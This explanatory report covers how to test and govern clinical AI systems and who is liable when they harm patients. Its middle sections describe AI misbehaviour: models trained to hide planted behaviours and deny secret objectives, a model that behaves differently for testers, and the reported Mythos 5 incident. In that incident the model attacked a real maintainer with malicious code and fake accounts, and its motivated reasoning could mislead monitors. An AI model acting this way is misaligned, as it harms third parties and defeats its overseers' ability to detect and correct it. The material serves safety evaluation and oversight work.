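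Sparse data can also distort what a model learns. Gottesman and colleagues trained a standard program on sepsis records and found that it tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Most of those patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, but hardly any had gone untreated. The program therefore had evidence that patients often died after aggressive treatment, but no evidence against withholding it. It makes sense to have an intensive care doctor read the recommendations, because they would notice this problem quickly.

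Gottesman and colleagues also checked whether the program's treatment choices were stable. They retrained it after changing only the random starting point of the step that groups similar patients. The new versions agreed with the original on just 26% of treatment choices. A hospital could ask any maker of a learned dosing rule to run the same check.

The AI Clinician's developers tried to keep it close to normal practice by restricting it to treatments that doctors chose fairly often. In 513 of the 750 patient states, more than 5% of patients had received the treatment it recommended. Komorowski and colleagues nevertheless described it as "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device. Estimates from old records are still used. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) reports one for its AI's recommendations, but it also relies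 on experts' ratings of each combination of doses, which do not require matching patients.

### Changing the reward

In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) tried to improve the AI Clinician's target. They used expert opinion and published research to define four unsafe decisions, then looked for them at 984,269 points in intensive care records.

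| Decision classed as unsafe | How often doctors made it when the situation arose |
|---|---|
| No vasopressor and little or no fluid, despite low blood pressure | 54% |
| The maximum vasopressor dose, despite high blood pressure | 3% |
| No fluid, despite low blood pressure and signs of too little blood volume | 54% |
| The maximum fluid dose, despite normal blood pressure and signs of fluid overload | 37% |

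The researchers added a 30-point penalty to the reward for each of these unsafe decisions and retrained the model. Doctors had made 21,489 unsafe decisions. The original AI Clinician would have made 20,079 and the retrained version 18,929. The penalty reduced the model's unsafe decisions by 1,150, or about 6%.

A penalty discourages a choice without forbidding it, so a hospital that wanted to exclude a dose altogether would need a hard limit in the software. The list covers only the dangers that experts thought of. Some of the "unsafe" decisions may have been sound, because doctors were more likely to leave low blood pressure untreated in patients who were otherwise less ill.

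The retrained model's estimated value was 90, compared with 99.5 for the original and 0 for the doctors. Festor and colleagues caution that such estimates depend directly on the reward. A model can score very well against a wrong target, so these estimates can't show whether the target was badly chosen.

*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) demonstrates a better test. Rhee, of the South Korean company JLK, studied drug treatment in 44,894 stroke patients, using a reward based mainly on disability three months later. The learned policy appeared to score 0.0101 higher than the doctors on the reward scale (p = 0.0002). But disability after a stroke depends heavily on how severe the stroke was, so the reward partly measured how ill each patient had been at the start.

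Rhee therefore predicted each patient's outcome from information that did not include treatment, and rewarded the policy only for results better than predicted. The advantage shrank to 0.0025 and was no longer statistically significant. The original result had received an excellent score on a standard check for unmeasured factors, because that check does not examine the reward. Rhee presents the correction as a stress test, not as proof of what the treatments do. The evidence comes from one national registry, but the correction needs only existing records and the maker's cooperation.

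### Silent trials

A silent trial tests a system on live patient data while hiding its output from the staff treating those patients. The hospital fixes the software version and decides in advance what would count as failure. Researchers then store the system's forecast or recommendation for each patient and later compare it with what happened. Hospitals already use silent trials for clinical prediction models.

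In a silent trial, staff never see the system's forecast, so it cannot cause the death it predicts. The trial also shows whether the system works with the data available when it makes the forecast. A model tested on completed records might do well because it used a blood result that reached the ward six hours after the forecast would have been made.

A silent trial can expose a bad target before anyone receives the wrong treatment. Researchers could test the imagined sedation system, which aims to keep patients still, by checking what doses it would have given during hours when nurses recorded a simple cause of agitation, such as an itchy bandage or a blocked catheter. If it regularly proposed more sedative in those hours, the hospital would have found the problem.

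However, a silent trial can't show how staff would react to the system's advice, or whether a recommended treatment that nobody gave would have worked. Closed-loop devices are especially hard to test silently because each change they made would alter the patient's next measurement, whereas in a silent trial that measurement reflects what the staff did.

Researchers also need a rule for when to reveal the hidden output in an emergency. If it suggests internal bleeding, an awake patient may already be telling a nurse about the pain, but a sedated patient may depend on somebody alerting the clinical staff. Alerting them makes the results slightly less reliable, but that seems acceptable.

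### Paired cases

In a paired-case test, testers give the system two versions of a patient's record, changing one fact that should not affect the advice. For the invented 71-year-old, one version might mention a son who visits every afternoon, while the other says she has no relatives. The system should estimate the same chance of recovery in both. Testers can also change the insurer to look for a commercial aim.

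Age needs more care because it often affects prognosis, so clinicians have to agree beforehand how much difference it should make. But a small change in age can still reveal bias. Running the same X-ray with the age set to 79 and then to 80 would have exposed the bias in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment.

The method needs far fewer cases than outcome monitoring because each case serves as its own comparison. Suppose testers run 200 pairs and the advice changes in 20 of them. The model recommends less treatment for the patient without relatives in 17 of those pairs and more in three. If the direction of the change were random, a split at least that uneven would occur about three times in a thousand. Testers should also run each version several times, because language models' answers vary from run to run.

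Researchers have used this paired design to test general language models on medical questions. In Basu's study, the changed fact was the patient's values, which should have affected the advice. In Kohane's growth hormone example, it was whether the model took the side of a specialist or an insurer.

Paired cases reveal only the differences testers think to look for. Removing the insurer's name may not help if the patient's postcode gives the same information. Paired cases also miss a commercial aim that affects everyone equally, since a model that recommends a sponsor's drug to every patient will recommend it in both cases of every pair. Testers could catch this by comparing the advice with independent guidelines. When a sponsor has influenced the guidelines, as the government alleged in the Practice Fusion case, the hospital needs to see who paid whom.

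### Unannounced test cases

A system may behave well only when someone is testing it. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised a laboratory emissions test and reduced pollution until it ended. A clinical AI could do something similar by design, or because its training rewarded good behaviour mainly in situations that looked like tests.

One way to detect misaligned behaviour is to mix unannounced test cases into routine work. Staff could take an old record for which specialists agree on the right treatment, change the name and dates, and submit it through the usual software. They would then compare the system's answer with its answer to an equivalent case during formal testing. A consistent difference would suggest that the system, or the people running it, can tell testing from routine use.

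The software has to intercept any order for the fictional patient before it reaches the pharmacy or a pump. The hospital also needs a private list of test records so that it can exclude them from its statistics and stop a nurse from searching for a patient who does not exist.

A small set of test cases can easily miss rare misbehaviour. If a system misbehaves in one relevant case out of 100, there is a 61% chance that 50 test cases will all look normal. Staff need about 300 cases for a 95% chance of seeing the problem at least once. They can reuse the cases after each software update, as long as the maker has not trained the system on them.

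### Alignment audits

None of these tests works well unless somebody already suspects what is wrong. An alignment audit, which is a structured search of a model for hidden or unintended goals and behaviours, can start without a specific suspicion. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measures how well such audits work by testing whether an AI investigator can find known hidden behaviours in models built for the purpose.

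Researchers trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. These included flattering every user, agreeing with users who were wrong, and a subtle bias towards self-promotion. The researchers implanted each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, then trained the models in one of two ways not to confess to it, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

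The investigator, another language model (Claude Haiku 4.5), questioned each model at length and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An automated judge counted the audit as successful if any guess was right. The table shows the success rates with ordinary conversation alone and with some of the extra tools.

| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
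| A second AI that generates many text fragments for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| A second AI that sets up many chats in which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| A second AI that writes many openings for the model's own answers | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Altering the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

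The three best tools rely on the idea that a model trained to guard its answers may still reveal something when it has to continue a document or write the user's side of a conversation. One model gave only positive feedback to researchers from the company Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. When it had to write user messages, it invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which led the investigator to the favouritism. With this tool, the investigator found the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. A clinical system that behaved better for hospital inspectors than for night staff would pose a similar problem.

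The second AI mattered as much as the tool. When the investigator had to write its own prompts for the same three techniques, it did no better than with conversation alone, partly because it often didn't use the techniques.

Some tools examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. A sparse autoencoder breaks the activations down into features that people can label, such as "AI governance". Another tool uses a separate model to describe the activations in words. On the easiest group of models, tools like these raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, the investigator did slightly worse with the tools than with conversation alone.

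More information did not always help. In one case, the autoencoder identified features about programming competitions, but the investigator failed to connect them to the model's cheating on programming tests. Altering models to make them more honest backfired because they often produced false confessions, which the investigator then pursued.

Audits using the best tool still missed the hidden behaviour 42% of the time. The hardest models to audit had learned the behaviour from example conversations and had the stronger training not to confess it. For these models, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool worked much better than simply talking to the model. Every model in the benchmark had a planted behaviour and the investigator knew to look for one, so the results do not show how often an audit would flag a harmless model. Sheshadri and colleagues add that planted behaviours may be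 easier to find than goals that emerge gradually in training.

None of the 14 behaviours was clinical. A hospital could reasonably ask a developer whether anyone has audited its model, which tools the auditors used and whether they had access to the model's internals. An audit that finds no misaligned behaviour should not count for much by itself.

### Asking the model

The easiest method is to ask the model whether it has a hidden objective. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, gave GPT-4.1 secret instructions alongside an ordinary task. In one example, it had to book travel for a group of visitors while secretly choosing only American Airlines, even when that was far more expensive. When the researchers later asked whether it had a hidden objective, the model always denied it.

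They then trained the model on 770 short exchanges in which it answered a school-level factual question, sometimes wrongly, and truthfully said whether its answer was right. None of the exchanges mentioned hidden objectives. Afterwards, the model almost always admitted to its secret instructions when asked, even though those instructions told it to keep them confidential. It falsely confessed in no more than 1% of cases. It revealed 28% to 100% of the details, depending on the task. Asking whether it had caused harm worked less well than asking directly about a secret objective.

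This is encouraging for detecting a commercial instruction that a vendor has hidden in a prompt, which is similar to the airline task. It is weaker evidence about detecting learned goals, because the model was given its objective as text, and a model might not be able to report a goal it acquired through training. The method also requires permission to retrain the model, which hospitals seldom have, and the training did not make the model any less likely to carry out its secret instructions.

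### When answers and conduct disagree

A model can also correctly say what it should do and then do something else. The clearest evidence comes from a July 2026 incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. AISI was testing the hacking abilities of Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, by asking it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI found that no real-world harm resulted.

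Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people or organisations. The model had internet access, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off.

In the technical report *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in simulation. Long tasks exceed what a model can process at once, so the software periodically replaces the earlier work with a summary. The researchers edited this summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

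With about four such edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. When the researchers let it continue the task, it attacked anyway in every run they observed, even with 16 edits. After they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in only three of 25 runs. Five other models also frequently attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that this would do harm. The size of this gap between answers and behaviour depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they saw a clear gap in just three models.

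Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training for good behaviour may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, though they lacked the information about training to confirm this. Anthropic investigated its own training but could not identify a single root cause. Although these were hacking tasks, the lesson applies fairly directly to hospitals. When asked, a dosing agent might correctly answer that it must never exceed the doctor's limit, but then prepare an order above that limit at 4 a.m. after repeatedly failing to raise the patient's blood pressure. Testers should therefore watch what the agent does through a whole simulated night.

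### Reading the model's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act. AISI's researchers had access to all of Mythos 5's reasoning and say they could not have understood the incident without it. But the reasoning was also misleading. Mythos 5 often concluded that the maintainer was a simulated character, on grounds that did not support this. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such files too.

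The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, and every one favoured the conclusion that allowed the attack. They call this "motivated reasoning". It can defeat a monitor that reads a model's reasoning by making the action look acceptable. In many other runs, the models attacked without considering harm at all. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack included explicit reasoning about harm.

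Reviewers should compare a clinical agent's reasoning with the patient's record. If the agent writes that a patient's grimace is "probably a reflex" and withholds pain relief, reviewers should look for evidence of a reflex in the notes.

The reasoning can also show why a model behaved well. AISI ran eight models through 100 further simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while the other six did so in 0% to 8%. When Mythos 5 did not try, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account. Opus 5, another Anthropic model, mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. A hospital that sees no violations should check whether its agent respected the limits or merely failed to get past them.

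### Models that suspect a test

Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of alignment if the model recognises the test. Mythos 5 mentioned in only 2% of runs that someone might be testing its alignment. Newer Anthropic models mentioned this much more often and also attacked less, so Järviniemi and colleagues cannot tell whether those models are better aligned or better at recognising tests.

A test can also exaggerate the danger, because a model that believes its surroundings are simulated may do things it would not do to real people. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results it was receiving were fabricated, which makes its 32% figure hard to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence. One reason to do so is that Mythos 5 had described its real targets as simulated.

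This is a practical problem for hospitals because simulated patients can look artificial. Their records may be too tidy, with no missing blood results or misspelt drug names. Altered copies of real records should be harder to recognise, and unannounced cases harder still.

The studies of audits, self-report and written reasoning all used general models. The nearest clinical example, *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (Eniolade, 2026), asked AI agents to test clinical prediction models, including one that predicts deaths in intensive care. Two of the three agents completed all 18 of their audits correctly. However, they followed written instructions for measuring security, privacy and calibration, and nobody can write equally exact instructions for finding an unknown goal.

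### Watching patients' outcomes

If every other method misses a harmful system, detecting it from the death rate may take a very long time. Suppose that 20% of a unit's patients died before it introduced a system and 22% die afterwards. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if nothing had changed, the unit needs about 6,500 patients in each period.

| Rise in deaths | Patients needed in each period | Total time for a unit admitting 1,000 a year |
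|---|---|---|
| 20% to 22% | About 6,500 | 13 years |
| 20% to 25% | About 1,100 | Just over 2 years |
| 20% to 30% | About 290 | 7 months |

Even if the unit already had good records for 6,500 earlier patients, it would need six and a half years of data after introducing the system. By then, about 130 more patients would have died. Staff, treatments and the mix of patients would also have changed, so the unit could not be sure that the system was responsible. Twenty similar units could pool data on 13,000 patients in about eight months if their records were comparable.

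A small rise in the overall death rate can hide a large rise in one group of patients. Suppose one patient in ten has no relatives, and the system doubles the death rate in this group from 20% to 40% while leaving everyone else unaffected. The overall rate rises only from 20% to 22%. If the unit looked at patients without relatives separately, it would need about 80 of them in each period to detect the increase, which would take a little over a year and a half. But it has to choose such groups in advance, because a unit that checked 20 groups at the 5% significance level would expect about one false alarm even if the system were harmless.

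Deaths are also a poor signal when a prediction is self-fulfilling, and some wrong goals may not change the death rate. For example, a patient kept too deeply sedated may survive with weaker muscles and frightening memories.

Units can get an earlier warning by monitoring what the system influences directly, such as sedative doses, hours on the ventilator and the number of patients recommended for comfort care only. A one-third rise in average sedative doses in the week after a software update would be a reason to investigate immediately, even if no patient had yet been visibly harmed.

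## Who is accountable when an AI-shaped decision harms a patient?

When monitoring uncovers harm, somebody has to explain what happened, and the patient or family may want compensation. Accountability covers both, whereas liability is only the legal responsibility for the harm. An AI system cannot be liable because it is not a legal person, so any claim has to be made against the people or organisations involved.

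In England and Wales, the main guide is a legal statement that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers, published in July 2026. It does not bind the courts, as the law firm Mills & Reeve points out, but judges are likely to take notice of it. Courts have decided very few cases about AI in medicine, so much of what follows applies older rules to new facts.

| Who may have to answer | What the claimant must prove | Main evidence | Who can act for the patient |
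|---|---|---|---|
| Treating clinician | Care below the professional standard, which caused harm | Notes, saved AI output, expert opinion | A litigation friend or the estate. Anyone can complain to the professional regulator |
| Hospital | An employee's negligence, or the hospital's own failure in choosing or running the system | Contracts, version logs, training and monitoring records | A litigation friend or the estate |
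| Developer | Careless design, or a defective product | Design files, test results and update history, mostly in the developer's hands | A litigation friend or the estate. The hospital may also seek a contribution |
| Regulator | An unlawful, irrational or unfair decision | Published reasons and official documents | Someone with a sufficient interest, through judicial review |

### Bringing a claim for someone who cannot

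A patient in England and Wales who lacks the capacity to conduct a court case sues through a litigation friend. The litigation friend is often a relative, and must be able to run the case fairly and competently and have no conflicting interest. If nobody suitable comes forward, the court can turn to the Official Solicitor, a public official who acts for people without capacity. Children also sue through a litigation friend, usually a parent. A judge must approve any settlement.

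Claimants normally have three years to sue, starting from the injury or from when they knew enough to investigate it. That period does not start for a patient who already lacked capacity when the injury happened, so a permanently incapacitated patient may face no deadline while she lives. A hospital that deletes its AI logs after three years could therefore have none left when the claim arrives.

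If the patient dies, her estate can sue, and so can people who depended on her financially. In the invented case, the son could not receive the fixed bereavement award, which goes to a spouse or partner, or to the parents of a child under 18. If he did not rely on his mother's income and she never woke up, the damages might be little more than her funeral costs, and investigating the recovery model could cost far more. Compensation claims therefore put little financial pressure on hospitals in the cases where the patient was least able to object.

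An inquest may serve such a family better. A coroner cannot decide who is liable, but can call witnesses, establish how the person died, and write to an organisation that needs to act to prevent further deaths.

All of this assumes the family knows there is something to investigate. English care providers have a legal duty of candour, which requires them to tell the patient, or a person lawfully acting for them, about serious safety incidents. The duty helps only if staff recognise an incident, and they may not when a forecast of death has come true because they acted on it.

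### The treating clinician

To win a negligence claim, the patient's side must prove that the clinician owed a duty of care, fell below the required standard and thereby caused harm. The duty is rarely disputed. The standard comes from *Bolam* (1957), under which a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would support what the doctor did. *Bolitho* (1997) added that the supporting opinion must withstand logical analysis.

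In its commentary *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), the law firm Clyde & Co expects this test to remain central. A doctor who does not understand a tool well enough, or fails to check its output appropriately, risks being found negligent. But following wrong advice is not automatically negligent. The claim against the doctor fails if responsible intensive care doctors would have relied on the same tool in the same way.

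Ignoring AI can also be negligent. The Taskforce gives the example of a radiologist who declines to use a system that is good at finding tumours. A doctor could therefore be criticised for following a system in one case and overriding it in another, and the courts have not yet said how much deference is reasonable.

Evidence about the doctor's reasoning matters more when the patient was unconscious, because only a patient who was awake can describe what the doctor asked and explained. Visiting relatives see only part of the care. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the English NHS, advises staff to record how they considered an AI's output and why they followed or overrode it. The law firm Clyde & Co recommends that doctors who consult a chatbot also record the prompt. That is reasonable before stopping life support, but nobody could do it for every change to a ventilator.

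Doctors employed by the NHS seldom pay damages themselves. NHS Resolution's schemes cover negligence in NHS care even when staff have used AI in unapproved ways, provided they were doing their job. The schemes do not pay to defend staff against criminal charges of gross negligence after they wilfully departed from procedure. Doctors more often risk their reputation, job or licence to practise.

### The hospital

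NHS Resolution thinks claimants are far more likely to sue the NHS organisation than the developer. A hospital is liable for the negligence of its employees, and may be negligent itself if, for example, it puts a system on a ward without training anyone to use it. It also owes patients a "non-delegable" duty of care, which means it remains responsible for the care taken in a task even if it hands that task to somebody else.

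According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability no regulation no caselaw no problem for English law*, the Taskforce concludes that an NHS trust could be liable for harm caused by a fault in a third party's diagnostic tool even if the trust took all reasonable steps. The trust would then have to seek a contribution from the developer.

How far this duty extends is less clear. Clyde & Co agrees that a trust probably could not escape liability by blaming a defective tool, but also describes a claim that fails because the clinician reasonably relied on an output that turned out to be wrong. The two positions are compatible if the outcome depends on why the tool was wrong. In *Woodland* (2013), the Supreme Court treated a non-delegable duty as a duty to ensure that whoever does the work takes reasonable care, not to guarantee a good result. On that reading, the trust would be liable if the developer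 had carelessly missed an error, but the patient might recover nothing from the trust if nobody could reasonably have found it.

The case will often depend on the hospital's records. NHS Resolution advises trusts to log which tools and versions were in use, and to keep training records and the thresholds for acting when a model's performance drifts. If a supplier updated the sedation software on Tuesday and a patient received too much sedative on Thursday, the version log may be the only way to link the dose to the update.

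### The developer

A claimant can sue a developer for negligence, but has to show what the developer did carelessly, usually from documents that only the developer holds. Getting these documents can take years, as in the nH Predict case.

The Consumer Protection Act 1987 offers an easier route because it requires no proof of carelessness. It makes a producer liable for a product that is less safe than people are entitled to expect. However, the Act may not treat standalone software as a product. Clyde & Co suggests that the Act may cover radiology equipment with built-in AI but may not cover a chatbot. In the invented case, the Act would probably cover the ventilator. It might not cover the recovery estimate if that runs as a separate online service, even though a wrong estimate could do more harm than a faulty ventilator.

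The Act also bars claims more than ten years after the producer supplied the product, even for children and adults without capacity. If a faulty controller gave a premature baby too much oxygen eight years after the hospital bought the machine, the family would have two years to sue under the Act. But the full extent of the damage might not be clear until the child was at school.

The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, is reviewing whether the definition of a product should include software. New Law Journal's *Medics ring alarm on hidden clinical negligence cost of AI* reports the Medical Protection Society's warning that the present definition could leave clinicians with all the legal responsibility for a defective system. The society defends doctors against claims, so it has an interest in moving liability to developers, but lawyers with no such role read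 the Act the same way.

A hospital can shift some of the cost of claims to the developer through a contract that requires the developer to carry insurance and reimburse the hospital. This affects the hospital's finances more than the patient, who can sue the hospital either way.

### The regulator

English courts seldom hold that a regulator owes a duty of care to individual patients, so a claim for damages against the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, would probably fail. A family could ask for judicial review of an MHRA decision, generally within three months, but if they won, the agency would usually only have to decide again. In practice, the MHRA answers to ministers and Parliament.

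Regulators may do more than the courts for a patient who has no relatives. The MHRA can investigate a device, the Care Quality Commission can prosecute a hospital, and the General Medical Council can examine a doctor's conduct, all without a litigation friend. But someone has to alert them, and on a ward that is usually a member of staff.

### Proving that the AI made the difference

A negligence claim can fail even when the negligence is clear, if the patient would probably have suffered the same harm with proper care. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor's delay cut a cancer patient's chance of surviving ten years from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords rejected the claim because the patient had less than an even chance to begin with, and English law does not compensate for a lost chance of recovery in such cases.

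This rule works badly for forecasting errors. Suppose an AI gives 100 comatose patients a 12% chance of recovery when the true figure is 40%, and their doctors negligently rely on it and stop treatment. Forty patients die who would have lived. No family can prove that its relative was one of them, so all 100 claims for loss of life could fail. If the true figure had been 60%, all 100 could succeed, even though the model made the same kind of error.

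The true figure is hard to establish because the deaths make the forecast look accurate. The claimant would need expert evidence or data from similar patients who stayed on treatment.

When negligence and illness combine to cause an injury, courts sometimes accept proof that the negligence materially contributed to it. The Taskforce sees no reason in principle why this approach could not apply to AI. It might help a patient whose muscles were weakened by both a long illness and excessive sedation, but it is unlikely to help the 100 families, because each patient would probably have died anyway.

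### Should a clinician have to approve every decision?

These rules leave the final decision to clinicians, and so do most regulators. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them, according to BMJ Future Health (2026). People disagree about whether this review protects patients.

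One argument for holding a named clinician accountable is that a consultant can explain the decision to the family, give evidence at an inquest and lose the right to practise, which a system or committee can't do. *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), from ai@cam, an AI initiative at the University of Cambridge, states that "Accountability cannot be automated." The argument is stronger for patients without capacity, because somebody has to form a view of their best interests and relatives need a person they can argue with. If a son thinks his mother squeezed his hand, for example, the consultant can go back and examine her.

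In the law journal article *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, Price (2025) replies that clinicians are poorly prepared to carry this burden. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* explains that many clinicians know little about how AI systems fail, and that automation bias affects even those who know more. Some failures are also invisible from the bedside. One algorithm that detected pneumonia from X-rays worked well at the hospital where researchers developed it but failed at others, because it had learned features of that hospital's surroundings instead of signs of disease. A doctor looking at one X-ray had little chance of discovering this.

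Time is the other constraint. Suppose a doctor covers 12 patients overnight and the system prepares five orders for each. Reviewing every order for three minutes would take three hours. The doctor will probably approve most of them faster than that, and the signature in the record will look the same however long the review took.

Price argues that, for now, hospitals should give clinicians a clear and limited role in overseeing AI, with training and support. In the longer term, Price wants regulators to test systems on the assumption that little expert oversight will be available, and experts to audit random samples of the systems' work. Price argues that this would also help places with few specialists, since a tool that is safe only under expert supervision is of little use where there are no experts.

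Random audits protect future patients better than current ones, and no test of a model can establish whether a particular patient would have wanted dialysis. Price's long-term proposal is therefore most convincing for narrow tasks with a measurable result, such as keeping blood oxygen within a range, and least convincing for decisions about whether to continue treatment.

Requiring clinician approval also has a problem, because naming a responsible person does not make that person's check effective. ai@cam itself warns that a clinician can remain nominally responsible for a decision that a system has already settled. Critics call such a clinician a "liability sink", someone who absorbs the blame for failures that others were better placed to prevent. NHS Resolution advises clinicians to always check AI results, but although a doctor can check a proposed dose against the chart, there is no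 comparable way to check a predicted 12% chance of recovery.

Much of the dispute eases when checking a model's reliability is treated as a separate task from judging whether its advice suits this patient. The developer and the hospital should answer for reliability, because it can be assessed only across many patients. The consultant should answer for whether the advice suits this patient, since that depends on examining her and talking to her family. The consultant is therefore a poor person to blame if the recovery estimate was wrong because the developer had tested the model on the wrong population, but should still answer for failing to examine the patient or speak to her son, even if the model was accurate.

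### The National Commission

In September 2025 the MHRA appointed a group of outside advisers, the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare. Its call for evidence ran from 19 December 2025 to 2 February 2026 and drew 761 responses. The health technology news site HTN reports in *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* that 73% of respondents disagreed that current regulation was sufficient to ensure safety and performance standards. People chose whether to respond, so the figure does not measure public opinion. It also combines groups whose answers differed widely.

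MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare Call for Evidence* (2026) gives those differences for the law on liability:

| Group | Existing law is unfit for AI | Existing law mostly works but has gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Patients and public | 75% | Not stated |
| Healthcare professionals | 50% | 36% |
| Healthcare providers | 49% | 33% |
| Industry | Not stated | 62% |

Another 14% of industry respondents thought the existing law was sufficient. Respondents agreed that the rules should be clearer and that responsibility should not rest on one person. They disagreed about who should be primarily liable, with some choosing the professional and others the hospital or the manufacturer.

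According to a UK government report on its evidence, the Commission also held a discussion with law firms, medical defence organisations, regulators and NHS bodies. Participants thought that clinicians, and through them the NHS, could end up bearing most of the financial risk when AI products fail. Calling a product a "decision support tool" can reinforce this, because the phrase implies that the decision, and so the mistake, was the clinician's. In a separate discussion, AI companies also worried about clinicians becoming liability sinks, but preferred clearer guidance to new legislation. Guidance alone would not close the gap in the Consumer Protection Act.

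The final report came out on 10 September 2026. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares the Commission's main proposal, staged authorisation, to a learner driver's L-plates. Hospitals would first use a new model under close supervision and tight limits, and the model would gain fuller authorisation only after performing safely in real care. The Commission also recommends continuous monitoring throughout a product's life, a public source of safety information about each device, and stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA. HTN adds that these powers would include fining manufacturers that break the rules.

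The Commission proposes that manufacturers, healthcare providers, professionals and regulators share responsibility, each with distinct duties. Contracts between a manufacturer and a hospital would state which risk controls each must run. The Department of Health and Social Care would bring health organisations together to make sure patients can get redress when care falls below a reasonable standard.

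Shared responsibility could improve on the present position, but only if it is clear who holds each duty. Otherwise each party can blame another. The Commission also made no specific recommendation on product liability law, the largest legal gap. In Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare*, Sarah Townley of Medical Protection regrets this omission but welcomes the report's recognition of the liability sink problem.

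*Recommendations for a future regulatory framework* (2026), from the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, is not yet policy. According to its publication page, a separate cross-government response will follow.

Patients without capacity barely feature in the published evidence. The Commission's focus groups included nine unpaid carers and six people with a learning disability, who set "red lines" around high-stakes decisions and wanted strong proof of safety. All of them, however, could speak for themselves. Under staged authorisation, a sedated patient could spend a week under a learner system without knowing, and so could not decline it as a conscious patient might. Hospitals would need to decide whom to tell on the patient's behalf, and whether an intensive care unit is a suitable place for the first stage.

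### The United States

American law draws a line between software that counts as a medical device, which the FDA regulates, and decision support that does not. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software for health professionals escapes device regulation only if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
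3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

A program that suggests an antibiotic and shows the guideline behind the suggestion might qualify. One that predicts low blood pressure from an arterial waveform fails the first condition. Under FDA guidance, software for urgent, time-critical decisions also fails the fourth, because the clinician would have no time to review anything. Much intensive care software is therefore subject to regulation.

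The fourth condition depends on what the software is intended to let clinicians do, whether or not they do it. A product could therefore meet it by displaying its reasons on a screen that busy doctors rarely read. The exemption thus relies on the same check that Price considers unreliable. It also gives developers a reason to design and describe their products as support for a clinician's decision.

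A guardian or the patient's estate can usually bring an injury claim, and state law governs most of these claims. The type of FDA review a device received can affect whether a claim may proceed. In *Riegel v Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the FDA's most demanding form of approval blocks many state claims about a device's safety. *Medtronic v Lohr* (1996) generally left such claims open for devices cleared through the easier 510(k) pathway, which most AI devices for intensive care have used. Patients may therefore find it easier to sue over a device that the FDA examined less closely.

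### The European Union

The EU's AI Act treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if the device needs an outside assessment before sale. Article 14 requires the provider to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or override its output, and stop it. Under Article 26, the hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

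The Act requires more than a signature. A hospital that left one untrained doctor to approve 60 orders a night would struggle to show that it had complied, so the Act addresses part of Price's objection while keeping a person in charge. But these duties do not yet apply to medical devices, because the EU has postponed the start date from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

Compensation comes from separate legislation, the new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The directive expressly includes software, while English law leaves open whether software is covered. A claimant must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but need not show that the developer was careless. Developers can also be liable for defects that arise from updates under their control.

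The directive also narrows the gap in evidence. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the developer refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. People who act for an injured person under national law can bring the claim, including on behalf of patients without capacity.

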